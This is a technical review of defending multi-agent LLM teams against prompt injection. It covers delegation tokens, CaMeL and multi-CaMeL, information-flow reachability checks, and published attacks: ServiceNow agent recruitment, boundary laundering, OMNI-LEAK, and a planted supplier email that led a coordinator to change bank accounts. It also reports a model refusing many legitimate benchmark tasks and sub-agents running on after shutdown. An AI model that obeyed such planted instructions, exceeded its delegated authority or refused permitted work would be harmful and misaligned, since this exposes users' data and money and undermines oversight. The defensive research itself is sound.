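Sandboxes and policy checks limit what each agent can do by itself. When agents give each other work, they also pass along authority, such as permission to pay a particular bill, and text, such as a description of the subtask or a report on the result. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking the two separately, with one graph of who gave authority to whom and another of where content came from and where it can flow. Even if a company tightly controls authority, an attacker's instructions can still spread through the text that agents exchange.

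### A sub-agent's rights

The rule for authority is that a sub-agent working on a subtask must not have rights that its caller lacks. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes this as a formula that applies every time one agent delegates to another:

sub-agent's scope = caller's scope ∩ sub-agent's role

Scope here covers resources, types of action and classes of data. Software outside the model computes the intersection, so a hijacked agent can't widen it by argument.

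Suppose the mail reader, which can only read support mail, sends the payment agent a request to pay a supplier. The payment fails because the mail reader's scope doesn't include payments, even though the payment agent's role does. If the request instead comes from an orchestrator authorized to pay City Power up to $200, the payment agent receives only that authority.

Muruaga proves that under this rule the blast radius can't grow as work passes down a chain. Each resource has a damage score, and an agent can reach only the resources in its scope whose score fits within its remaining damage budget. The intersection can't widen the scope, and the budget can't grow as long as each sub-agent starts from what its callers have already used. Without that condition, an orchestrator could reset the budget by delegating. Muruaga's implementation gave the expected result in all 99 test chains of two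 to eight steps.

Taken literally, the rule also means that an orchestrator must hold every right that any of its sub-agents will need, so hijacking it would do more damage than hijacking any other agent. A designer can reduce this risk by setting the upper limit on rights for each task, as in the coding-agent design described earlier, and giving the orchestrator no tools of its own. A hijacked orchestrator could then misuse those rights only by assigning work to sub-agents.

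### Credentials that expire and only shrink

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) implements the rule with signed tokens. In its banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request, not just in a document the agent has read.

An agent can use its own token to derive one for a sub-agent. The new token covers the same action and resource. It can't allow more uses or expire later than the original, and it must allow fewer further delegations, so every chain of delegation ends. Before a tool runs, a gateway checks every token in the chain, back to the one the policy engine issued, and refuses the call if any of them has been revoked. Each token works only for a named agent in a single session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that agents can therefore communicate without gaining each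 other's permissions.

Their system blocked all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, while benign task success fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. But AgentDojo tests one agent at a time, so its results measure the checks on individual calls, not delegation. The researchers ran each configuration once and did not try attacks adapted to the defence.

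*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a similar scheme as an extension to OAuth. A central service issues a replacement token each time work passes to another agent. The user's identity stays the same, the permissions can only narrow, and a counter records how many agents have been involved so far. The token in Raut's example lasts five minutes. OAuth's token exchange can already record who acted for whom, but Muruaga points out that it doesn't compute a narrower scope at each step. Raut's proposal is a draft, and its May 2026 version expired on 23 November.

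A token's expiry time only approximates the end of the task. Surapani and colleagues note that a token may still be valid after the task is finished, or may expire halfway through. The platform should revoke the token when the sub-agent reports back, with the expiry time as a fallback in case no report arrives.

Narrowing permissions also can't determine which agent may use a permission when only one use is left. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes this problem for two sub-agents that hold the same narrow right. If the orchestrator gives each of two sub-agents a token for one payment to City Power, the company could pay the bill twice without either sub-agent exceeding its permission. To prevent this, the payment system has to keep a shared count of payments made with both tokens.

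### What a signature proves

A signature shows who produced a message, but not what its sender is allowed to do. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested authorization checks on a simulated medical claim that passes from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's. The checks rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including altered amounts, impersonated senders and repeated requests. The fifteenth attack added permission to approve reimbursements to the permissions that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's. It was accepted because the check compared the list of participants with the expected list but didn't compare each participant's permissions with those of the participant before it.

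In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent was malicious. It had its own signing key and a second key that the participants shared to protect the authorisation. It raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the protection with the shared key and signed the new request. The request passed every check because the shared key proved only that one of the participants had written the authorisation, not that the patient's agent had agreed to it.

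Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the original issuer's signature throughout the chain, or using credentials that a holder can restrict but not expand, such as macaroons, a type of token from 2014. An orchestrator could limit a macaroon to a particular task, recipient or time period before passing it on.

### Agents that recruit each other

Some platforms make it easy for an agent with few permissions to use those of an agent with more. The Hacker News (2025) reported on tests of ServiceNow's Now Assist agents, which handle work such as help-desk tickets. AppOmni, which sells security for business software, found that the platform grouped agents on the same chat channel into one team by default. It also made each agent "discoverable", so the platform could recruit it when another agent couldn't finish a task alone.

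Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher, set up one agent that read and summarised tickets and another that could read and change records. Only an administrator could use these agents. He then used an account that couldn't read other people's tickets to file a ticket containing hidden instructions. When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with it, the platform brought in the second agent, which copied a confidential ticket's contents into Costello's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to email data out of the system.

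This is another case of the confused deputy. By default, the agents ran with the rights of whoever started the conversation, so they pursued the goal in Costello's ticket with the administrator's rights. Limiting agents to their user's rights is good practice, but it didn't help here because the administrator could do almost anything. Under the rule about callers, the second agent would have received only the first one's rights, so it could have read the confidential ticket but not written its contents anywhere.

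ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk. AppOmni recommends that a person approve outgoing email and changes to records. It also recommends continuous monitoring, which it sells, and putting agents into separate teams so that a harmless one can't recruit a powerful one. An attacker could still use anything the agents within one team can do.

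### Which links carry the attacker's text

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how often planted text succeeds at different points in a team of agents. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, with an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each, and counted an attack as successful when an agent did something outside its role. They then added four defences, separately and together.

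| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text at each agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
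| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Attacks through tool outputs succeeded most often, with poisoned documents the highest at 48%. Attacks through messages between agents came second. A filter on what users type would miss both. The order is more useful than the exact rates, because Paul and Nandy tested three models from 2024 and reported the worst result for each attack. They also report an overall attack success rate of 4.2% with the defences combined, but weighting their figures by the number of attack types gives about 3.2%.

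The result for signed messages is hard to take at face value. Signatures block messages from outsiders who have got into the channel, but a misled agent still signs with its real key. If a poisoned document misleads the retrieval agent, that agent will sign its misleading report, just as the hospital's agent signed the false claim. Paul and Nandy argue that injected instructions can't forge a valid signature, but in this case the attacker doesn't need to forge one. To keep an attacker's words out of genuine messages, the system has to track where the words came from.

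### How CaMeL protects one agent

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design mentioned earlier, adds this kind of tracking to the Dual LLM pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send some meeting notes to the person named in them as the project lead:

1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the notes, finds the lead's address and sends the notes there.
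2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the notes as a variable, and the planning model never sees them.
3. To find the address, the program calls a quarantined model, which reads the notes but has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it carries their tag.
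5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies. One policy might forbid sending the notes to anyone who isn't allowed to read them.

As in the Dual LLM pattern, planted text can't add steps but can still change the data those steps use, for instance by putting a false address in the notes. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the tags are there to catch this. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address stays labelled as untrusted wherever the program uses it.

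An agent has "control-flow integrity" if a plan made from the user's request and other trusted information fixes which tools the agent can call and in what order. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which branch the agent takes, but the data can't add new branches.

### When every agent is protected but the team is not

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked whether a team has this property if each of its agents does. They built a team of three agents, each running its own copy of CaMeL with GPT-5.2. An orchestrator could call a database agent and a notification agent that could send email and Slack messages. The user asked the team to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants' details. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

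The database agent's planner wrote a program to fetch the records. The orchestrator's planner wrote a program to get the records, have the quarantined model summarise them, and paste the summary into a request to the notification agent. Neither planner received the records, and each wrote the same program with and without the planted text.

The notification agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request. Its planner therefore read the summary, including the attacker's instruction, as a trusted command, and wrote a program that sent the message to Julie and then emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next.

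Protecting each agent separately still has some value. In an earlier attack called OMNI-Leak, planted text makes a database agent query a private database that the user didn't ask about. The attack works only if the database agent changes its plan, which CaMeL prevents. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw the attack fail in all five trials. That result would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, so CaMeL's design is stronger evidence of protection than the trials.

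### The proof and its assumptions

The researchers also argue that the failure is general among teams arranged as a tree, where each parent agent calls its children as tools and each child treats its parent as its user. They claim that such a team lacks control-flow integrity if it has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, even when each agent has that integrity on its own.

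The proof assumes that agents can carry out a reasonable range of requests. For any tool an agent has, some request must make it call the tool and return the result. For any two tools, which may be the same, some request must make it call one and then call the other with an argument that depends on the first call's result. Calling another agent counts as using a tool.

Take the agent that has the untrusted tool. Since it isn't alone in the tree, it must have a child or a parent:

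- **It has a child.** Some request makes it read the untrusted data and then send the child an instruction that depends on that data. The child's plan now depends on the untrusted data.
- **It has a parent.** Some request makes it return the untrusted data to the parent, which then calls it again with an instruction that depends on the data. The agent now plans from the same data that it had kept away from its planner the first time.

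The proof shows that at least one request exposes the team, but a team that only fetches records and displays them to the user may never receive such a request.

A designer can also make the second assumption false by limiting what agents send each other to fixed fields, such as the office assistant's order number and request type. Untrusted data can then affect only which prewritten request is sent, and the definition of control-flow integrity allows this. The claim is a warning about agents that communicate in ordinary language, as most do.

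### Separate channels for instructions and data

For teams that need ordinary language, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which splits each call from a parent agent to a child into a plain-language message, which the child's planner reads, and a set of named variables, which the planner doesn't see. The child's program can fetch the variables only while it runs.

The interpreter enforces the split. It doesn't allow the message to depend on any tool's output, so anything an agent has looked up must be passed as a variable. Each variable keeps its tags when it moves to another agent.

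In the job applicant example, the orchestrator would send the fixed sentence "send the provided content to the recipient", with Julie's name and the summary as variables. The notification agent's planner would write a program that sends one Slack message. The attacker's instruction might still reach Julie as part of the summary, but it could no longer make the agent send an email as well.

No planner sees untrusted data, so replacing each call to a sub-agent with that sub-agent's own program would give a single plan for the whole team, with every possible branch fixed in advance. An attacker can still influence which branch the team takes. For example, if the plan approves a claim when a report describes it as valid, a forged report can get a false claim approved. Policies that use the tags could prevent some of these attacks, but the researchers tested the system without policies so that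 the results wouldn't depend on which ones they chose.

In multi-CaMeL, the planner writes every instruction before any data arrives. Adding a separate data field to an ordinary team of agents would not give the same protection, because the orchestrator's model reads one sub-agent's report before it writes to the next and can copy planted text into the instruction.

### The MultiAgentDojo results

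To test the design, the researchers adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark for teams of agents. They kept the original 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attack goals, divided the tools in each setting among two to four sub-agents, and added an orchestrator. They grouped the tools by subject, so the email agent, for example, both reads and sends mail. The results therefore don't show how a team divided by exposure to untrusted text would have performed.

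They ran 949 attack cases per model with no CaMeL, with CaMeL on each agent separately, and with the joint protocol. The first three columns of figures show attack success and the last three show benign task success:

| Model | Attacks: no CaMeL | Attacks: separate | Attacks: joint | Tasks: no CaMeL | Tasks: separate | Tasks: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
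| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

Protecting each agent separately removed nearly all the successful attacks, despite the flaw the researchers found. The joint protocol removed the rest, about nine in 4,745 cases, all of which were boundary laundering. In one, the user asked the team to send two people feedback on their websites. The orchestrator pasted the text of a web page into its request to the Slack agent, whose planner then also sent the attacker's link to a colleague.

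On this benchmark, protecting each agent separately lowered benign task success by 23.5 percentage points, and the joint protocol lowered it by almost nine more. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra loss modest. That is fair for Fable 5 but not for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost more than 13 points each. On these figures alone, a company might reasonably stop at separate protection. The better argument for the joint protocol is the job-applicant attack, which shows what an attacker can do by deliberately targeting the gap.

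The researchers found that stronger models generally coped better with the restrictions. The joint protocol lowered the completion rates of GPT-5.5 and Flash Lite by 20.6 percentage points each, which was a quarter of the tasks GPT-5.5 had completed without protection but three quarters of Flash Lite's. Fable 5 scored low because it refused 52 of the 97 legitimate tasks, perhaps associating the benchmark with attacks. Of the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 91.1% without protection and 84.4% with either form of CaMeL.

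A second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, has an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. On the 112 tasks that were possible to complete, separate protection lowered performance by 21.6 points on average, and the joint protocol lowered it by another 3.2. The joint protocol's effect again varied by model, with GPT-4.1 losing a further 16 points and Flash Lite gaining six.

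Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner has to commit to a program before it sees any data. If a search result shows that the job needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can take that step only if the planner already allowed for it in the program. In some runs on AssetOpsBench, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the orchestrator's program continued without detecting the mismatch.

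Some completed tasks also suffered in quality. In one run of the website example, the joint protocol blocked an attack and the team sent both people their feedback. But the planner had written that feedback into its program before the team fetched either page, including praise for one site's "clean design".

### Why zero is not immunity

GPT-5.5 also had an attack success rate of zero with no defence, but that doesn't prove it can't be hijacked. Muruaga cites a public competition with 272,000 attempted injections, in which all 13 frontier models complied at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Zero successes in 949 cases makes a true rate above about 0.4% unlikely, but only for attacks like those in the benchmark. Nobody rewrote the benchmark's fixed attack texts to get past the joint protocol.

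The joint protocol has a stronger basis than GPT-5.5's score, because its design explains why the attacks fail. But that explanation depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss an influence that passes through a condition. Suppose a program sets a message to "routine" and changes it to "urgent" if an email contains a request to do so. Without that request, the message stays "routine" and may keep its trusted label, although the email's content determined the outcome. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter, so untrusted data could influence a message that should be free of it.

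The guarantee also covers only trees of agents that call one another directly. It doesn't cover agents that message each other as equals, pass work through a queue or share a memory, such as the office assistant's customer notes. Peters-Gill and colleagues think the same principle could apply to those systems if every route between agents kept instructions apart from data, but they haven't built such a system or proved the guarantee for one.

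## Checking what the agents can do together

Suppose one agent reads strangers' email, another reads private records, and both send notes to a third agent that makes payments. The third agent never opens an email or a record, but a stranger's instructions and the company's private data can both reach it through the notes. Someone who reviewed each agent separately could miss this and approve all three.

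*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this. Two agents that can't reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together if the result needs something from each of them. The mathematics is simple, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. In 900 records of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several others first. Those were ordinary tasks, not attacks, so the figure shows only that these dependencies are common. Spera works for a software vendor and has a provisional patent on a method for checking such dependencies.

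### A team that pays suppliers

Alhindi uses his accounts-payable team to show how to find such combinations before a team starts work. The user talks to a coordinator, which assigns work to three agents. The invoice agent gets invoices from a separate email agent and checks them against the firm's orders and receipts. The approval agent approves payments, and the payment agent makes them.

The table marks each function with the labels from the inventory, shortened to U (untrusted input), P (private data) and C (consequential action).

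| Agent | Labelled functions |
|---|---|
| Email | Read the inbox (U) |
| Invoice | Read the records (P), write to the ledger (C) |
| Coordinator | Read the bank's status (P), add a payee (C), stop an agent (C), write to the ledger (C) |
| Approval | Read the records (P), approve a payment (C), write to the ledger (C) |
| Payment | Read the bank's status (P), make a payment (C), write to the ledger (C) |

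The ledger is a shared record of who did what. Agents can add entries but can't edit existing ones. No agent has all three labels, so each one satisfies Meta's Rule of Two on its own.

### The algorithm

The team check uses reachability analysis, which follows the links in a network to find everywhere that something can get to from a given start. It has five steps:

1. For each agent *a*, list the functions it can call, F(*a*), with their labels.
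2. Draw an edge from agent *x* to agent *y* if *x* can pass text to *y*, either by sending it a task or a reply or by writing to a tool that *y* reads.
3. Start from every agent with a U function and follow the edges as far as they go. The agents found, including the starting ones, form the set R(U).
4. Do the same from every agent with a P function to get R(P).
5. Flag every agent that is in both sets and has a C function.

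The team breaks the rule if

∃ *a* ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(*a*) contains a function labelled C

In words, the team fails if untrusted text and private data can both reach some agent that can take a consequential action.

### Four of the five agents fail

In the accounts-payable team, untrusted text enters through the email agent. It can reach the invoice agent in the email agent's reply, and then the coordinator in the invoice agent's report. The coordinator can pass it to the approval and payment agents, so R(U) contains all five agents.

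Private data starts at the other four agents. It can also reach the email agent, because the invoice agent writes the email agent's tasks and could include something from the records. R(P) therefore contains all five agents too. The email agent passes only because it has no consequential function, and the other four fail.

The check doesn't rank the failures. The invoice agent's only consequential function is writing to the ledger, but it gets the same flag as the agent that can move money. If a designer decided that adding a ledger entry was harmless, only three agents would fail the check.

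A diagram of which agents delegate to which would miss one of the routes that email text can take to the approval and payment agents. The invoice agent writes notes in the ledger, and those two agents read them. Alhindi names this as the way email text reaches them, although his policy file also lets the coordinator send them tasks directly. If a designer tried to close that direct route by letting the coordinator send only fixed fields, a stranger's words could still get through in a ledger note.

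Coding agents can pass text through shared files in the same way. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes labels that stay with the files. If one agent reads private data and then writes a file, the file gets a private label, and so does any agent that reads it. The system then blocks that second agent from sending data over the network or running arbitrary programs, unless an authorised step has removed the private material from the file.

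### Forty runs of each team

The analysis shows where text can go, but not how often a model will pass it on or obey it. To find out, Alhindi put a malicious email in the team's mailbox along with two legitimate invoices from other suppliers. The email came from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the email account, and contained a genuine invoice for a real order. It said that the supplier had changed banks and included a note asking any AI assistant to update the supplier's bank account before approving the invoice. The user then asked the coordinator to process the mailbox.

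Alhindi ran the original team 40 times. He then replaced the email agent with a parser, an ordinary program with no language model, and ran the new team 40 times. The parser returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, or reports that the email isn't an invoice.

| Outcome | Original team | Team with a parser |
|---|---|---|
| The note reached the coordinator | 23 of 40 runs | 0 of 40 |
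| The coordinator changed a supplier's account | 7 of 40 runs | 0 of 40 |
| The team paid the attacker | 0 of 40 runs | 0 of 40 |

In one of the seven runs, the coordinator also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers. The firm lost no money because the approval agent had approved each invoice with the old account before the coordinator made the change. But the bank's list of payees was now wrong, so the next payment to those suppliers would have gone to the wrong account. A test that counted only stolen payments would have missed this.

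A gap as large as seven against zero would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Zero in 40 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, but the design is a better reason to trust the result, because the note was not in any of the parser's fields and so no agent received it.

Values in fixed fields can still be false, so the invoice agent has to compare them with the order. The check leaves the parser out of R(U) because it assumes the fields can't carry instructions. That assumption is reasonable for a number in a fixed format, but a supplier name needs more care. The safest approach is to accept only names already in the firm's records.

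The result also depends on the other labels. Alhindi treats the firm's records as private but trusted. If those records included text copied from suppliers' delivery notes, they would also be a source of untrusted text, and the team with the parser would fail the check.

The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because Alhindi tested one model (gpt-4o-mini), one attack email and one team, which he designed. A different model might pass on or follow the note more or less often.

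### The same weakness in another team

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026), the source of the database attack that CaMeL stopped, provides evidence from more models. The agent team it studies has an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that sends email. The database agent can read a private table of staff details only when the user has permission to see it. An attacker without that permission plants text in a public table and waits for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question. The database agent then fetches staff members' social security numbers, and the orchestrator tells the notification agent to email them to the attacker.

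The team check would have flagged this design. The database agent reads untrusted text and private data, and both can travel through the orchestrator to an agent that sends mail.

Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 attack cases per model, with every agent in the team using the same model:

| Model | How often the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Once every 4–9 queries |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Once every 9–20 queries |
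| GPT-4.1 | Once every 17–56 queries |
| o4-mini | Once in all 3,000 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never |

The ranges cover three database sizes and attackers with and without knowledge of how the tables were organised. Even a low success rate can matter in a busy system. The researchers calculate that at one success in 500 queries, a company of 100 people could leak the data within five days, assuming about one query per person per day.

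Claude Sonnet 4 did not repeat its perfect score against a different attack. In a version without the notification agent, the attacker tried to get the system to copy the private data into the public table, and this occasionally worked. The database agent could therefore write as well as read, so in that version it broke the Rule of Two by itself.

A careful agent in the middle of a team doesn't necessarily stop an attack either. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, the attack succeeded once every 6 to 16 queries. The database agent had reworded the planted instruction, so the text that reached the orchestrator wasn't obviously malicious. A designer therefore shouldn't delete an edge from the graph just because the agent it leads to has resisted attacks in tests.

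### When a team needs the full text

A parser works when the team needs only a few fields, but an agent that summarises customers' complaints has to read them in full. For teams with such an agent, Alhindi suggests removing private data from the exposed agents, removing their ability to act, or cutting the links through which the text arrives. Running the check again then shows whether the change was enough.

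Removing private data can make a team of agents pass the check without making it safe. The attack on the supplier's account needed no private data, only the planted note and the coordinator's power to change payees. Alhindi gives the P label to functions that return private data, whereas Meta's rule also covers access to sensitive systems, such as a bank. Under Alhindi's narrower label, an agent that reads strangers' email and can change payees would pass if no private data could reach it. A designer can fix this by also giving the P label to functions that access sensitive systems, or by reviewing every consequential function that untrusted text can reach.

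Removing the coordinator's power to register new payees would have worked better here. If a person had to register them, none of the seven account changes could have happened. The coordinator would still fail the check because it can stop agents and write to the ledger, but an attacker would lose the coordinator's most valuable function.

To cut a link, a designer must find every route untrusted text could take. Suppose the firm wants to keep the email agent because suppliers write long explanations. It could stop the invoice agent from writing to the ledger and limit its report to an invoice number and a yes-or-no verdict. Untrusted text could then reach only the email and invoice agents, and neither would have a consequential function, so the team of agents would pass the check. A misled invoice agent could still give a false invoice a "yes", so the approval agent should check the records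 itself.

Cutting a direct link can be counterproductive if the same information then goes through the coordinator. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation without language models. They assumed that once an agent handles sensitive information, the system marks everything that agent does afterwards as sensitive. They measured the share of tool calls marked sensitive, since a security policy might block those calls.

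In a 20-call task with four sensitive calls and five working agents, sending everything through a central coordinator raised that share by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Using more agents lowered the share, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But if every agent can contact every other, the number of links to monitor rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. No arrangement eliminated the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove marks.

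Their result doesn't mean that adding links makes a team safer, because an extra link can never make R(U) or R(P) smaller in the reachability check. A direct link helps when it replaces a route through the coordinator and the old route is closed.

A company could also monitor the links it can't cut. *MESA* (2026) ranks the links between agents by how much damage an attack through each one would do. Monitoring the top 20% prevented 32.2% of attacks, about 95% as many as monitoring every link. Even monitoring every link would therefore stop only about a third of the attacks.

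### Where the graph comes from

The check is reliable only if its graph is accurate. Alhindi builds the graph from the list of permissions that the seL4 kernel enforces, so an agent can't call a tool or contact another agent by a path that the graph leaves out.

Companies that use ordinary agent frameworks can often extract a similar graph from their code. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents APSIS, a tool that reads a workflow's source code and maps its steps, the data that passes between them and any state they share. It looks for design faults such as endless loops and overwritten results, not for prompt injection. On 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, it found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its warnings were right. Chen and colleagues also found that about three quarters of real workflow faults depend on what each step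 does and can't be seen in the shape of the graph. Similarly, two teams of agents with identical graphs can have very different powers, so the graph also needs security labels.

Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier tool for finding possible attacks. It maps the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, and marks which tools are untrusted, which handle sensitive data and which could send data out. It then scores the dangerous sequences. Snyk sells security software, and its announcement gives no test results. Alhindi objects that such tools examine one agent at a time, using a configuration that nothing enforces. If an agent has a login or a shell that the configuration doesn't mention, the map will omit some of the sequences available to it.

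### Teams that create agents while running

Alhindi's check suits a team, such as an accounts office, whose agents, tools and links are all fixed before it starts. Many orchestrators create sub-agents as they need them, so there is no complete graph to check in advance. seL4 can grant and revoke permissions while a system runs, but the analysis would then have to account for every change.

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, model what happens each time agent *a* creates agent *b*. The set of agents A gains a member, and the set of parent–child links E gains a link:

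A ← A ∪ {*b*}, E ← E ∪ {(*a*, *b*)}

The new agent may also inherit some or all of its parent's memory. If the parent has read a malicious email, the child can start work with the attacker's text already in its prompt. In a standard installation of OpenClaw, Cai and colleagues showed that sub-agents could inherit memory without restriction and use resources that their roles didn't need. One sub-agent could also shut down another with the same parent. The faults also appeared with models from five other vendors, which suggests they come from the framework rather than a particular model.

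If a team changes over time, the check also has to include what each agent has already read. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's email in the morning, loses access to the inbox at noon and gets permission to make payments in the afternoon. A check of its current permissions would find nothing wrong at any point in the day, but the stranger's text could still be in its memory when it starts making payments.

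A company can avoid some of this difficulty by checking the largest team its platform allows, with every possible role and link. Removing agents or links can't make untrusted text reach further, so if the largest team passes, every smaller version does too. The check works only if the platform blocks any role or link outside the plan and the graph counts inherited memory as a link. It may flag combinations that would never occur in practice.

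A parent agent might not decide what a sub-agent will do until the job is running, so *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends checking each permission request during the job instead of relying on fixed roles alone.

*L3M* (2026) describes a harness that restricts each new agent to its parent's permissions. Permissions can change later, and may come from a grandparent, so the design also sets a limit for the whole tree of agents. Neither measure controls where text goes.

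*SafeFlow* (2026) tracks text while the agents are working by copying security labels along with messages and retrieved data. It checks the labels before a risky action, such as sending data out. If they form a forbidden combination, it blocks the action unless the task requires it and the destination is authorised. A model can't remove a label by explaining why the data is harmless. This approach doesn't need a complete graph in advance, but labels build up as agents share information, which is the problem Gregory and colleagues found in their simulation.

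*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents may keep running unsupervised after someone shuts down the agent that created them. The platform should pass the shutdown on to every sub-agent and revoke their permissions. Until it has done both, those agents still belong in the graph.

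## Choosing a model for each role, and whether small models are easier to secure

Permissions and rules about messages limit an attacker whichever language model runs each agent. A company still has to choose the models, and small, specialised ones can look safer. Two well-known arguments favour building AI systems from many limited parts. One from 2019 recommends limited tasks, largely for safety, and one from 2025 recommends small models, mostly to reduce costs.

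### Bounded services instead of one general agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that very capable AI could be a large collection of services rather than one general agent with its own goals. Each service would do a particular kind of task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

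Drexler was writing about superintelligent systems that might pursue harmful goals, long before attackers began hiding instructions in the email that AI assistants read. Several of his safety arguments still apply because they depend on limits at a component's boundary, not on what happens inside it. The main one is that a component can't pass on information it never received, no matter how it encodes its messages. For example, a mail-reading agent without access to payroll data can't leak anyone's salary, however capable its model is.

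He also suggests controlling what a system remembers between tasks and watching which services it calls. A food-production system would normally call services for preparing and delivering food, but might trigger a warning if it looked into making neurotoxins. Developers can test separate components more easily, and can have independent systems check each other's proposals.

His other arguments concern capability and cost. Engineers already build products by combining specialised parts, and he expected AI development to continue in the same way. He saw little reason to build a general agent if services could do the same work.

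Drexler expected that optimising a system for one task would remove everything irrelevant to it, leaving "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is hard to apply to language models, because developers make most of today's agents by narrowing a general model with a prompt and a list of tools. The model keeps its other abilities, and an attacker may be able to use them.

Narrow roles and permissions don't require small models. Drexler argues that a service with a limited task can safely have broad knowledge of the world, and that this knowledge helps with tasks such as translation. Such a translation service would be a narrow agent with a large model.

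### Objections to the services argument

Shah doubted that services would stay competitive. He thought deep learning had shown that a system trained to do a whole job usually beats one that people assemble from parts, as happened in computer vision and language processing. He therefore expected that once someone could build a general agent, it would outperform a set of services at most tasks.

This is a stronger objection to specialised models than to narrow permissions, because a company can run the same general model in every role and still give each role different tools. It then keeps the model's broad abilities, although dividing the work can still make agents less effective. For example, the bug-fixing agent that received no information from the bug report fixed nothing.

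Shah also pointed out that a set of services isn't automatically safe, because some services will still take high-impact actions, and one wrong action could be catastrophic. Drexler accepts much of this. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services working together might develop risky behaviour that nobody intended.

In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai gave the example of someone asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer and getting a plan that would wipe out humanity. The service has done a bounded task, but the plan is dangerous because other machines may carry it out. Shah replied that people can inspect a plan more easily than a planner's hidden goals, though he couldn't fully explain why he thought this made the problem easier. But Wei Dai was imagining a developer who had removed human review to save time.

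The same thing happens on a small scale in a team of agents. The email agent in the accounts-payable team could not change a supplier's bank account, but its report went to a coordinator that could. Limiting each agent's task makes the team safer only if there are also limits on what one agent can get another to do.

### The case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by NVIDIA researchers, defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and runs fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

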